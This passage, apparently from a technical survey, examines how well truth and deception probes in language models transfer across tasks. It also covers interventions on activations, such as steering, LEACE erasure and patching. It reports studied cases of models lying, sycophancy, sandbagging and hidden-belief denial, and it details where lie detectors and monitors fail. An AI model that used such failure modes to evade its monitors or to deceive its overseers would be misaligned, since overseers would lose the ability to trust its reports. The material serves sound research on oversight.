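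The first serious setback was a very simple one. When Levinstein and Herrmann repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment and negated the statements, the probes lost roughly 20% of their accuracy, as Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. Bürger and colleagues explained such failures in 2024 by two directions in the activations. One separates true from false in every sentence, and the other does so in affirmative sentences but reverses in negated ones. If τ is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one, a probe that gives weight a to the general direction and b to the other has

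score = aτ + bτp.

On affirmative sentences this is (a + b)τ, and on negated ones it is (a − b)τ. This is the mixed detector described earlier, with negated sentences as the conflict set.

In sentences about cities, the quantity τp has a plain meaning.

| Sentence | True? | Do the city and country belong together? |
|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | Yes | Yes |
| The city of Paris is in Australia. | No | No |
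| The city of Paris is not in Australia. | Yes | No |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | No | Yes |

A probe that only registers whether the two names belong together is perfect on affirmative sentences and always wrong on negated ones.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found both behaviours in one model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama with 32 layers. They trained a probe at every layer on affirmative sentences about cities. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new sentences of the same kind. On negated sentences, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, but the probes in the middle layers transferred well. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied,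 each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more.

Poulis and colleagues conclude that the early probes mainly capture polarity (whether a sentence is negated). Polarity alone can't explain a score near 0 on negated sentences, because a probe that detected only the word "not" would treat them all alike and score about 0.5. The probe must be using a feature that varies among negated sentences, and the obvious candidate is whether the names belong together. On either account, the model seems to combine this association with the negation only in later layers. A developer who chose a layer by its score on affirmative sentences would have had no reason to prefer layer 20 to layer 7.

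Transfer can also fail without negation. Poulis and colleagues included statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the first probe missed information that was there. Longer lists also make longer sentences, so length may have contributed to the first probe's low score.

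Transfer also depends on the prompt. Probes trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly to facts about cities when the model only read the statements. When the prompt began with an instruction to judge whether each statement was correct, the probes' average AUROC on the factual tasks was 0.96. A failed transfer test may therefore reflect what the model was doing with the text as much as it reflects the probe.

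### What wording alone would have predicted

Garg calculated floors for several of the transfer results that Marks and Tegmark published for two Llama-2 models. Each floor is the score of a classifier that sees only words and short strings of characters, trained on the same statements as the probe and tested on the same new ones. The figures are accuracies, so guessing gives 0.50.

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
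|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, affirmative and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities, affirmative only | Cities, negated | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" statements | "Smaller than" statements | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The first two rows are the best evidence for truth probes in this literature. The wording of number comparisons does not help to judge whether a Spanish word means "dog", and training on both affirmative and negated sentences rules out a probe that only detects which names belong together. The probes could still be detecting another property that accompanies truth on settled facts, such as being widely accepted.

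The last row shows that an inversion can easily arise without any representation of truth. A high first number usually makes a "larger than" statement true and a "smaller than" statement false. A classifier that learned the "larger than" pattern therefore gets every "smaller than" statement wrong. The 13B probe did barely better, so we can't infer much from its failure about whether the model represents truth.

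The floor of 0.35 in the third row has a similar cause. The negated dataset repeats every pair of city and country with "not" inserted and the label reversed, so the text classifier mislabelled pairs it had memorised. The normalised score is not meaningful when a floor is this far below chance. Garg instead compares the probes directly with the floor and with 0.50. The 13B probe is well above both, while the 70B probe is close to the floor.

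### Is truth different for every task?

Azizian and colleagues draw a much more pessimistic conclusion from failed transfer. They trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct on seven tasks, including general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. Probes transferred between the general-knowledge tasks but mostly failed elsewhere. For most pairs of tasks, the cosine similarity between the probes' weight vectors was below 0.5 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Probes with more similar weight vectors transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59.

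Training on more tasks did not solve the problem. Probes trained on six tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on it directly, and so did a more elaborate detector that combined 16 small neural networks. Azizian and colleagues also used labelled data from the seventh task to find the best weighted sum of the other six tasks' probes, but this still did worse than the probe trained directly on the seventh. They conclude that models probably have several "geometries of truth" that cannot be reconciled.

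Stricter thresholds can reduce the number of wrong answers a probe classifies as correct, but they also make it reject many more correct ones. On a new task, a probe classified an average of 34% of wrong answers as correct. Setting the threshold from errors on several other tasks cut this to 9%, but the share of correct answers classified as correct fell from 52% to 24%.

Azizian and colleagues studied the model's own mistakes, which is one reason for caution. When a model gets a biology question wrong, it often doesn't have the right answer anywhere, so a probe can only detect signs that the question was too hard. Those signs may well differ between biology and arithmetic. A model reading "The city of Paris is in Australia" does have the right answer. Probes for a model's mistakes and probes for false statements it reads could therefore behave quite differently, even if the model had a single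 representation of truth.

### Five types of truth and two types of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both sides are right. On their view, a model's activations contain some directions that separate true from false everywhere, some that do so in only one domain, and many in between. Their main experiments use a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and statements of five types:

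- Definitional: "A triangle has three sides."
- Empirical: "Water boils at 100°C at sea level."
- Logical: "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C."
- Fictional: "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor."
- Ethical: "I told the jury the correct information."

Probes trained on any one type transferred well to the others. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on two further datasets.

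The first of these datasets contains sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and maths questions, then asked again with a biography of an expert user who favoured a certain answer. They counted a response as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer for the user's. For comparison, they kept the question and biography the same but had the user favour the model's original answer.

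The abandoned answers may not be lies. The model changed its answer only 8.5% of the time, and more often when it was unsure, so it may sometimes have deferred sincerely to an apparent expert. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only answers the model had originally given a probability above 0.5, or only questions it had first answered correctly. These checks weaken the objection, but a person who is 60% sure might still reasonably defer to a professor. Also, the model agrees with the user in both halves of each pair, and the label depends on whether the user's answer differs from the model's own. A probe trained on these pairs could therefore score well by detecting that difference rather than a lie.

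In the second dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. True statements now break the user's expectation, so Ying and colleagues count them as lies. A probe trained on this dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary types. We should expect any probe that picked up factual truth to score below 0.5, because the "lie" label meant a true statement in training and a false one in testing. With the training labels reversed, the same probe would score about 0.72. The failure is largely due to how one defines a lie, as in the case of the Ptolemaic astronomer.

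In the other direction, the probe scored about 0.55. A probe that followed only factual truth would score near 0 on the second dataset, and one that followed only the user's expectation would score near 1. The actual score fits a probe that gives similar weight to both, but the unusual prompt may instead have disrupted the probe.

### What joint training shows

Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the domains. It did well on every domain, about as well as the best single-domain probe. They take this to confirm that general truth directions exist even where transfer between pairs of domains fails.

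This probe's training data included every domain in the test, so its success isn't transfer. Its success also doesn't require a shared representation of truth. Suppose truth in domain 1 shifts the activations by three standard deviations along one direction, truth in domain 2 shifts them by the same amount along a perpendicular direction, and each direction contains only noise in the other domain. Each domain's own probe then has an AUROC of 0.98 in its own domain and 0.5 in the other. A probe that uses the sum of the two directions has an AUROC of 0.93 in both, even though the domains share no truth direction.

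Azizian and colleagues found something close to this. Their probe trained on all seven tasks did about as well as a plain sum of the seven separate probes. Ying and colleagues also suggest that their general directions may be combinations of specific ones. We therefore can't distinguish the two views by training on all the domains together, but we can by leaving a domain out of training and testing the probe on it. A probe trained on any one of the five ordinary types of truth works on the other four, so those types do share something. The evidence that sycophantic lies share it too is much weaker.

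### Measuring whether two probes agree

Ying and colleagues also explain why perpendicular probes can still transfer to each other. Ordinary cosine similarity treats all 8,192 numbers in an activation vector alike, but in their data almost all the variation lies along fewer than 100 directions. They therefore weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much the activations vary in each direction and how those variations are related. For probes with weights w_A and w_B,

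similarity = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)].

Suppose the data has two uncorrelated dimensions, with a variance of 100 in the first and 1 in the second. The probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so their ordinary cosine similarity is 0. Their weighted similarity is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1) ≈ 0.98, because both probes give the same weight to the first dimension, which has almost all the variance.

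Across pairs of datasets, a linear fit on the weighted similarity predicted transfer AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity. This is less surprising given that the weighted similarity is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of the probes was trained on that kind of data and classifies it almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores closely follow its scores must classify well too. Calculating the similarity also requires a probe trained on labelled data from the new domain, and anyone who has those labels can measure transfer directly.

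The formula still shows that perpendicular weight vectors are poor evidence for separate representations of truth, which removes one of Azizian and colleagues' arguments. The transfer failures they report don't depend on any measure of similarity, so the formula doesn't affect them.

### Erasure, steering and the effect of chat training

To look for directions of limited scope, Ying and colleagues erased the information that linear probes could use to judge one type of truth, then trained new probes on what was left. The new probes were still perfect on the types they were trained on, but they fell to chance on the erased type and failed on some others. Which other types they failed on depended on both the erased type and the training type. This pattern is hard to explain with either a single truth direction or a completely separate direction for each type.

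In another experiment, Ying and colleagues removed the directions that worked across domains, then searched each domain for directions that worked only there, and found several. However, a shortcut would also predict truth in one dataset and nowhere else. They acknowledge that using a language model to write most of the false statements may have introduced spurious features.

Steering provides some evidence that these directions are more than quirks of the data. Ying and colleagues added each direction to the internal computation of the 8-billion-parameter Llama while it processed 1,024 factual questions, and measured how much more probable the right answer became relative to a wrong answer of the same kind. The domain-specific directions raised the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 on average, which increases the odds of the right answer by about 5%, and the general direction lowered it by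 0.07, which reduces them by about 7%.

These effects are too small to change many answers. The comparison also isn't quite fair to the general direction, because the questions tested factual knowledge, which most of the specific directions came from, while the general direction also had to cover sycophancy. The specific direction for sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. Still, the experiment shows that a direction can detect falsehood well across many domains and not help make a model more accurate.

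Transfer also depends on how developers train the model after pretraining. Probes trained on ordinary truths detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that this difference may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but the comparison doesn't show that it causes the behaviour. The drop is a reason to repeat transfer tests whenever developers retrain the monitored model.

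### Lie detectors that learned the setting

Whole language models trained as lie detectors can fail in much the same way. Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 examples from eight families of models in twelve settings designed to elicit lies. Fine-tuning raised the detectors' AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar types of lie, but on other types they scored 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than the same model without fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and longer training did not close the gap between familiar and other types.

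Surface similarity between lies predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories did. Detectors trained on one kind of sycophancy worked reasonably well on other kinds. Those trained on factual lies did not work on role-play, and those trained on other types of lie almost never caught deliberate underperformance. Each detector seems to have learned the surface features of lies in its own setting, such as agreement with the user or a claim of inability.

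The labels are a possible alternative explanation. Hopkins and colleagues first labelled responses by simple signs, such as a changed answer, and then had GPT-5 review them with full information about each case. The review changed about 25% of the labels overall and 46% for one type, in which a model judges a text differently when told that it wrote the text.

If a share e of the labels in each class is wrong at random, even a perfect detector has an expected AUROC of only 1 − e. With a quarter of the labels wrong, the limit would be 0.75, very close to the detectors' score on new types of lie. But the main experiments used the reviewed labels, and the detectors reached 0.95 on familiar types, so the rate of random errors there can't be much above 5%. Systematic errors are harder to exclude. If the reviewer always mistakes a certain kind of confusion for a lie, a detector can learn that mistake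 in one setting and score no better for it in another.

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations. Two are labelling problems that Smith and colleagues had already described. A supposed lie may be only a habit, or the prompt may have changed what the model believed. The third is that a model may have no access to the reasons for its answer. If so, training it to report them cannot work. Models without fine-tuning were better at judging whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than at answering "Did you lie?", which gives the third explanation some support.

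### When broader training data help

Training on more varied data can help, but studies disagree about how much. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether answers were correct. Probes trained on a single dataset had AUROCs of 0.39–0.66 on others, and joint training on several datasets raised this to 0.73–0.91. Ying and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new ones, while training on more than 40 datasets made transfer robust.

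Training on varied styles also helped in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), which tests Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Deception probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data but collapsed when the style of the text changed. Probes trained on several styles had an average AUROC of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they had not seen.

Hopkins and colleagues trained on half of their lie types combined and tested on the other half, but found no benefit from combining them. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on six tasks did not transfer to a seventh. *Latent Undertow* (2026) used a much larger collection, training probes on 28 datasets to detect the intent behind a text and testing them on the 29th. All five kinds of probe failed badly on several held-out datasets, and on one their accuracy was below 3%. The paper attributes the result below 3% to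 a shift in the scores, which a new threshold might correct. It concludes that the broadly trained probes had learned a mixture of intent and the surface features that accompany it.

These results are compatible if transfer depends on which correlations the added data break. Varying the style breaks the correlation between style and deception, so a probe can't rely on it, and the test on new styles checks whether the probe still works without it. Adding factual lies to sycophantic ones doesn't prepare a detector for a model that plays chess badly on purpose. If so, developers should choose new training data to break the correlations between deception and the other features they suspect the detector relies on. The number of datasets is a poor guide to how well a detector will transfer.

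Transfer may be harder when the lies come about in a different way. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on 31 open-weight models. When prompts induced the lies, all four detectors did better on more capable models. Cooney then tried them on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs and deny them. Every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well, with 82% accuracy averaged over lies and honest answers. Its success was partly because Cooney had used the same reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs.

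### Looking for the part that transfers

A probe can also fail when its training data contains all the information required. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-play scenarios in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. They tested it on scenarios that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had used with the 70-billion-parameter model, where AUROCs were at least 0.96. In the smaller model, AUROC ranged from 0.874, on whether a trader admits insider trading when questioned, to 0.606, on deliberate underperformance.

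Yoo and Skapars then broke the training activations down into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. They kept the first 100 and used labelled examples from the new scenarios to search for the few that worked best together there. The probe's weights still came only from role-play. With between 8 and 15 components, the probe did nearly as well as one trained on the new scenarios. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the original probe.

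The search shows what is possible, but a developer can't use it without labels for the new situation. Yoo and Skapars therefore had a language model read the training examples at the extremes of each component, describe how they differ, and rate how well that difference would apply elsewhere. They then trained a new probe on the 19 highest-rated components.

| Test scenario | Original probe | Components chosen by description | Components chosen with labels |
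|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on an insider trade | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The method closed 78% of the gap in the first case and 25% in the second. These results are promising for a procedure that uses no data from the new scenarios, although Yoo and Skapars tried it on only one model and one training set. The improvement doesn't show that the chosen components represent deception, because a language model's description of a few examples is only a hypothesis about what a component encodes.

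### What a failure rules out

When the labels are sound, a clear failure refutes the claim that a detector's score follows the intended concept, because the concept was present in some of the new examples and absent from others, and the score did not change accordingly. This result applies only to the detector tested, with its particular layer, token and training data. For example, the Llama probe that failed on negated sentences at layer 7 would have passed a few layers later.

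A failed transfer is much weaker evidence about the model. Jayabahu demonstrates this with a model trained by reinforcement learning in the game described earlier, where it should tell an ally the truth about a secret bit and lie to an opponent. The trained model lied to the opponent every time. At the final layer, a truth probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on opponent trials, averaged over three training runs. Probes fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the activations still encoded the true bit, and the first probe's failure does not show that the model had learned to hide it.

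The second set of probes had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the reason for the improvement. The prompt also states the secret bit, so the probes may only be reading a copy of it. Even so, the result refutes the claim that the information was gone.

Refitting a probe can also make the model appear to have changed. Jayabahu refitted a truth probe for each of 14 system prompts, and the AUROCs on opponent trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. But a single probe fitted under another prompt scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. Comparisons between prompts or versions of a model should therefore report results from a fixed probe alongside those from the refitted ones.

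The evidence that a model lacks a concept is stronger when even a probe trained on the new data fails. In Poulis and colleagues' experiments, a probe trained on sums with three operations reached only 0.59 on new sums of the same kind when the prompt asked whether they were correct. The model may not have worked out the answer, or it may have stored the answer in a form that a linear probe cannot read, or at tokens other than the last one, the only one they probed. Checking whether the model can judge the same sums correctly in its output would help, because a model that answers correctly must have the information somewhere.

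## Intervening on the model's activations

A model can contain information that it never uses to produce its behaviour, and a probe that reads this information may still be accurate, transfer well and pass every conflict set. To test whether a model uses what a probe reads, researchers change the activations while the model runs and check whether its output changes as they predicted.

### Editing a board inside a network

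In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million transcripts of random legal games. A transcript only lists squares, so the network was never shown the board or the rules. The move it ranked most likely was still legal 99.99% of the time. A version trained without games that began with one particular opening move, out of four possible, did almost as well, so memorising transcripts can't explain the result.

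Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. A small non-linear probe got 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on the untrained network.

To find out whether Othello-GPT used this information, they edited one square at a time. They changed the activations in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed, and repeated the edit at each later layer because the network partly restored the original state. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each illegal move predicted and each legal move missed as an error. The edit reduced the average number of errors per case from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

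After the edit, the network's predictions changed to almost exactly the set of moves that the rules allow on the edited board. If the edit had changed only the probe's output, the network would have kept predicting the old moves or started predicting arbitrary ones. The results on impossible boards also count against the explanation that the network recalls which moves usually follow a sequence, because no legal sequence leads to those boards.

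Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe could read the board after all. Othello-GPT represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, so "mine" switches colour every turn. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate, while those for black, white and empty reached only 75%. They could also flip a disc in the model's representation by adding the probe's direction for the new state to the activations at every layer. There were 0.10 errors per case with this edit, compared with 2.72 without it.

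Garg has since calculated accuracy floors for these probes, using a predictor that is given who placed each disc but ignores later colour changes. This predictor is 80% accurate for black, white and empty, so the linear probe's accuracy of about 75% is no evidence that the network tracks those changes. For "mine", "yours" and "empty", the floor is 81%, and the linear probe closes over 90% of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy. This probe therefore detects more than who placed the discs, and the edits show that the network uses the information the probe detects.

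### Ways to change activations

Most experiments on language models use one of five operations. In the formulas below, h is the original activation vector, h′ is the edited one, and w is a direction of length 1.

The simplest operation is to add a direction, which is called steering:

h′ = h + αw.

The number α sets the strength of the edit. A probe with weights w scores every edited input exactly α higher. When α is large, the activations may be unlike any that the model normally produces, so a change in behaviour may show only that the edit damaged the model.

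Projection removes the component of h that lies along w:

h′ = h − (w·h)w.

Since w·h′ is always 0, this probe now gives every input the same score, but a different probe may still detect lies. Suppose lies have activations of (1, 1) and honest answers have activations of (−1, −1). Projecting out the direction (1, 0) leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which a new probe can separate perfectly.

Repeated projection, also known as iterative nullspace projection, removes a probe's direction from the activations, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. This can remove hundreds of directions, which may destroy a lot of other information.

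*LEACE* (2023) presents a method of the same name that erases a property in one step. Let μ be the average activation and Σ the covariance matrix. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) writes it, the formula is

h′ = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ),

where Σ^(−1/2) rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, and P projects onto the directions in which the rescaled activations are correlated with the label. If the label is yes or no and δ is the difference between the two groups' average activations, this simplifies to

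h′ = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

LEACE moves each activation some distance along δ so that the two groups have the same average, and it does this with the smallest possible average squared change for an edit of this form. No linear classifier can then have a lower expected loss than a constant guess. However, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that equal averages don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5. If positive examples score 1 nine times out of ten and −9 the tenth time, and negative examples always score 0, both groups average 0 but the AUROC is 0.9.

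The fifth operation swaps activations between two inputs and is usually called activation patching. For example, a researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activations of one component. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activations in place of the component's own. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the component probably helps the model recall where landmarks are. To swap only along a direction w, from input A into input B, the formula is

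h_B′ = h_B + (w·h_A − w·h_B)w.

The inserted value comes from a real input, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose a strength. But that value may never occur naturally alongside the rest of B's activations.

### Information that BERT contains but does not need

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used repeated projection to compare what probes can read from the language model BERT with what BERT uses. They erased six linguistic properties from BERT's last layer, one at a time, and measured how well it could still predict words. In the main version, the input included the word to be predicted, so accuracy started at 94%. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

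| Erased property | Probe accuracy before erasure | Accuracy of guessing the most common label | Word prediction after erasure | Word prediction after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76% | 11% | 7% | 12% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 90% | 13% | 12% | 56% |
| Broad parts of speech | 92% | 32% | 62% | 90% |
| Named entities | 94% | 86% | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 59% | 94% | 94% |
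| End of a phrase | 83% | 59% | 94% | 94% |

Probes detected phrase boundaries far better than chance, yet erasing them did not harm BERT's predictions. Erasing grammatical relations, which probes detected less accurately, ruined its predictions. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance was close to zero, although six cases are too few to measure it well. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have finished using phrase boundaries by the last layer, so the result doesn't show that it never uses them. When BERT had to predict hidden words instead, erasing phrase boundaries lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point.

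The large effects in the table are less reliable than they look. To erase grammatical relations, Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions from activations that have only 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random ones did nearly as much damage. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer reran the first three tests in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025). For grammatical relations and detailed parts of speech, repeated projection did less damage than removing random directions, so it gave no evidence that BERT used either property.

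LEACE erased grammatical relations by removing only 41 directions, and word prediction accuracy fell from 94% to 87%. Removing 41 random directions left it at 94%. BERT therefore seems to use grammatical relations, but most of the collapse after repeated projection came from the loss of other information. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave BERT the correct grammatical labels back and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered to 97% after LEACE but only to 87% after repeated projection, which again suggests that repeated projection had removed more than the labels.

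### Erasing the concept and its companions together

Even a precise method can erase the wrong feature if the concept is correlated with something else in the data. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe may use a correlated feature even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Their proof concerns probes that maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. Giving the correlated feature some weight widens the margin if that feature helps separate those examples.

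Suppose a model's activations for a tweet are (C, S), where C is 1 or −1 for the author's gender and S is 1 or −1 for positive or negative sentiment. A sentiment classifier uses only S. A gender probe trained on data where gender and sentiment are correlated learns the direction (0.8, 0.6). Projecting this direction out of the activations changes the second number from S to 0.64S − 0.48C, so the sentiment score now depends on gender. A positive tweet used to score 1 for either gender, but now scores 0.16 if C is 1 and 1.12 if C is −1.

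Kumar and colleagues observed this kind of damage in real classifiers that they had trained not to use the concept. In one case, the classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words. Whenever contradiction and negation words were correlated in the data, repeated projection eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. Researchers using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on negation.

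LEACE has the same limitation, because it removes all linear information correlated with the label. If every lie in a dataset follows an instruction to lie, δ contains both the difference between lies and honest answers and the difference between the instructions that preceded them. Erasing "lying" would then erase the instruction too, and the model might become honest only because the request to lie had disappeared. A developer can reduce this problem by calculating the erasure from data in which lies are as common as honest answers, both with and without the instruction. Kumar and colleagues also recommend testing any removal method on a classifier known not to use the concept, since a good method should not make the classifier start using it.

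### Directions that work without normally being used

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that a swap can change the output exactly as predicted even though the network doesn't normally use the swapped direction. Their example is a network with three hidden units. It takes a number x, computes the activations (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second unit plus the third, so the output is x. The first unit carries the input but isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected to the output but is always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third.

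If we run the network on the number 1 and swap in the value from the number 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, the activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input were 5. Neither of the first two units normally affects the output, but the swap uses the first unit's information to change the second unit, and changing the second unit changes the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Projection can produce it too, since removing the same direction from (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1) and lowers the output from 1 to 0.

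Makelov and colleagues found what seems to be a real case in GPT-2 Small, a language model. When a sentence mentions Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should answer "Mary". They searched one layer's hidden units for a direction that carries the order of the names, choosing the one that pushed the model most strongly towards the wrong name when swapped. Swapping along it removed 47% of the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds. But swapping all of those hidden units' activations removed none of the preference, which suggests that the units do not normally matter for this task. When they kept only the part of the direction that can affect the layer's output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%.

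A direction in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, did much better. Swapping along this direction removed 141% of the preference, enough to reverse it. The same check reduced that figure only to 128%.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this check can reject a direction that everyone accepts. In the three-unit network, the obvious choice is the third unit alone, (0, 0, 1). The part of it that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along that part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But the swap formula requires a direction of length 1, and this part is shorter. Rescaling it to length 1 gives an output of 5, but the same procedure also gives 5 for the supposedly illusory direction. The check therefore rejects both directions or accepts both, depending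 on the scaling. Makelov and colleagues say that the distinction is artificial in this small network, because rotating the hidden layer makes the two directions exchange roles.

Wu and colleagues also point out that swaps along the direction in GPT-2's hidden units changed the model's answer only 4% of the time, compared with 75% for the direction in the residual stream. They regard 4% as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that several components may contribute to an answer, so one that consistently shifts half of the log-odds matters even if it can't change the answer alone. The two sides disagree over the word "illusion", but neither thinks the swap shows that the model normally gets the order of the names from these hidden units.

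A developer who tests a probe should therefore be suspicious if a swap along one direction has a larger effect than a swap of the whole component. Editing along the difference between the two groups' average activations also helps. In the three-unit network, real inputs differ only along (1, 0, 1), so an edit in that direction leaves the inactive second unit at 0.

### Choosing an outcome that separates the concept from a rival

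An effect on behaviour shows that the model can use something along the direction, but that something could be a shortcut. Suppose a developer trains a probe on instructed lies, subtracts its direction while the model is under instruction to lie, and finds that the model now tells the truth. We'd expect this result if the direction represents lying, but also if it represents the instruction, because the model would then behave as though nobody had told it to lie.

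The developer therefore needs a test for which the two explanations predict different results. One option is to subtract the direction when a model lies without being told to, perhaps to hide a failed task. If the direction represents lying, the model should become more honest. If it represents the instruction to lie, nothing should change, because there was no instruction. A similar test can check whether the direction represents general obedience instead. If the model has been told to answer in French, subtracting an obedience direction should make it less likely to do so, while subtracting a lying direction should not.

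| Result of subtracting the direction | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies become true answers, and equally large edits along unrelated directions have no such effect | The model can use something along this direction when it lies on instruction | Whether this is lying, the instruction or obedience |
| Uninstructed lies also become true answers, and the model still follows harmless instructions | The direction carries information about lying and not only about the instruction or obedience | Other rivals, and how reliable the probe's score is |
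| Instructed lies stop, but uninstructed lies continue | The model uses the direction mainly for the instruction | Whether the probe also gives some weight to lying |
| Nothing changes | The behaviour doesn't depend on this direction at this layer | Whether the probe detects lies accurately |

The Othello edits are persuasive because each should lead the model to a particular set of legal moves, and few rival explanations would predict the same set. "The model became more honest" is a much vaguer outcome that many different edits could produce.

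Even the second result in the table can't replace a conflict set. The mixed detector described earlier gives a weight of 0.3 to lying and 0.7 to a rival feature, so steering along its direction changes both. If the model's behaviour depends only on the lying part, it will change exactly as the concept predicts, but the detector will still flag 79% of honest answers that have the rival feature. The intervention doesn't reveal these false positives because it tests what the model does with the direction, so a conflict set is still needed to test what moves the detector's score.

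### When an intervention has no effect

A probe can be accurate even if steering the model along the probe's direction doesn't change the model's behavior. Nyoma's failure to induce lies by adding a direction is evidence against the claim that the model uses that direction, but not against the probe's accuracy. Similarly, the small effects that Ying and colleagues got by steering along truth directions don't refute their probes.

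A failed intervention isn't always good evidence that the model doesn't use the information. The edit may have been too weak, or the model may have used the information at an earlier layer. Later layers may also undo the edit, as happened in Othello-GPT when Li and colleagues changed a disc at only one layer. Before drawing a conclusion from a null result, a developer should check that the same method works on a behaviour known to depend on the edited information.

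A model may also have more than one way to produce the same behaviour. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, Othello-GPT often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board. It may have learned simpler rules for boards with few empty squares. But editing its internal representation of the board late in the game made the predicted moves match the edited board, with only 0.11 errors per case. The network was apparently still using that representation even when it had another method available.

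### Whether causal features make better detectors

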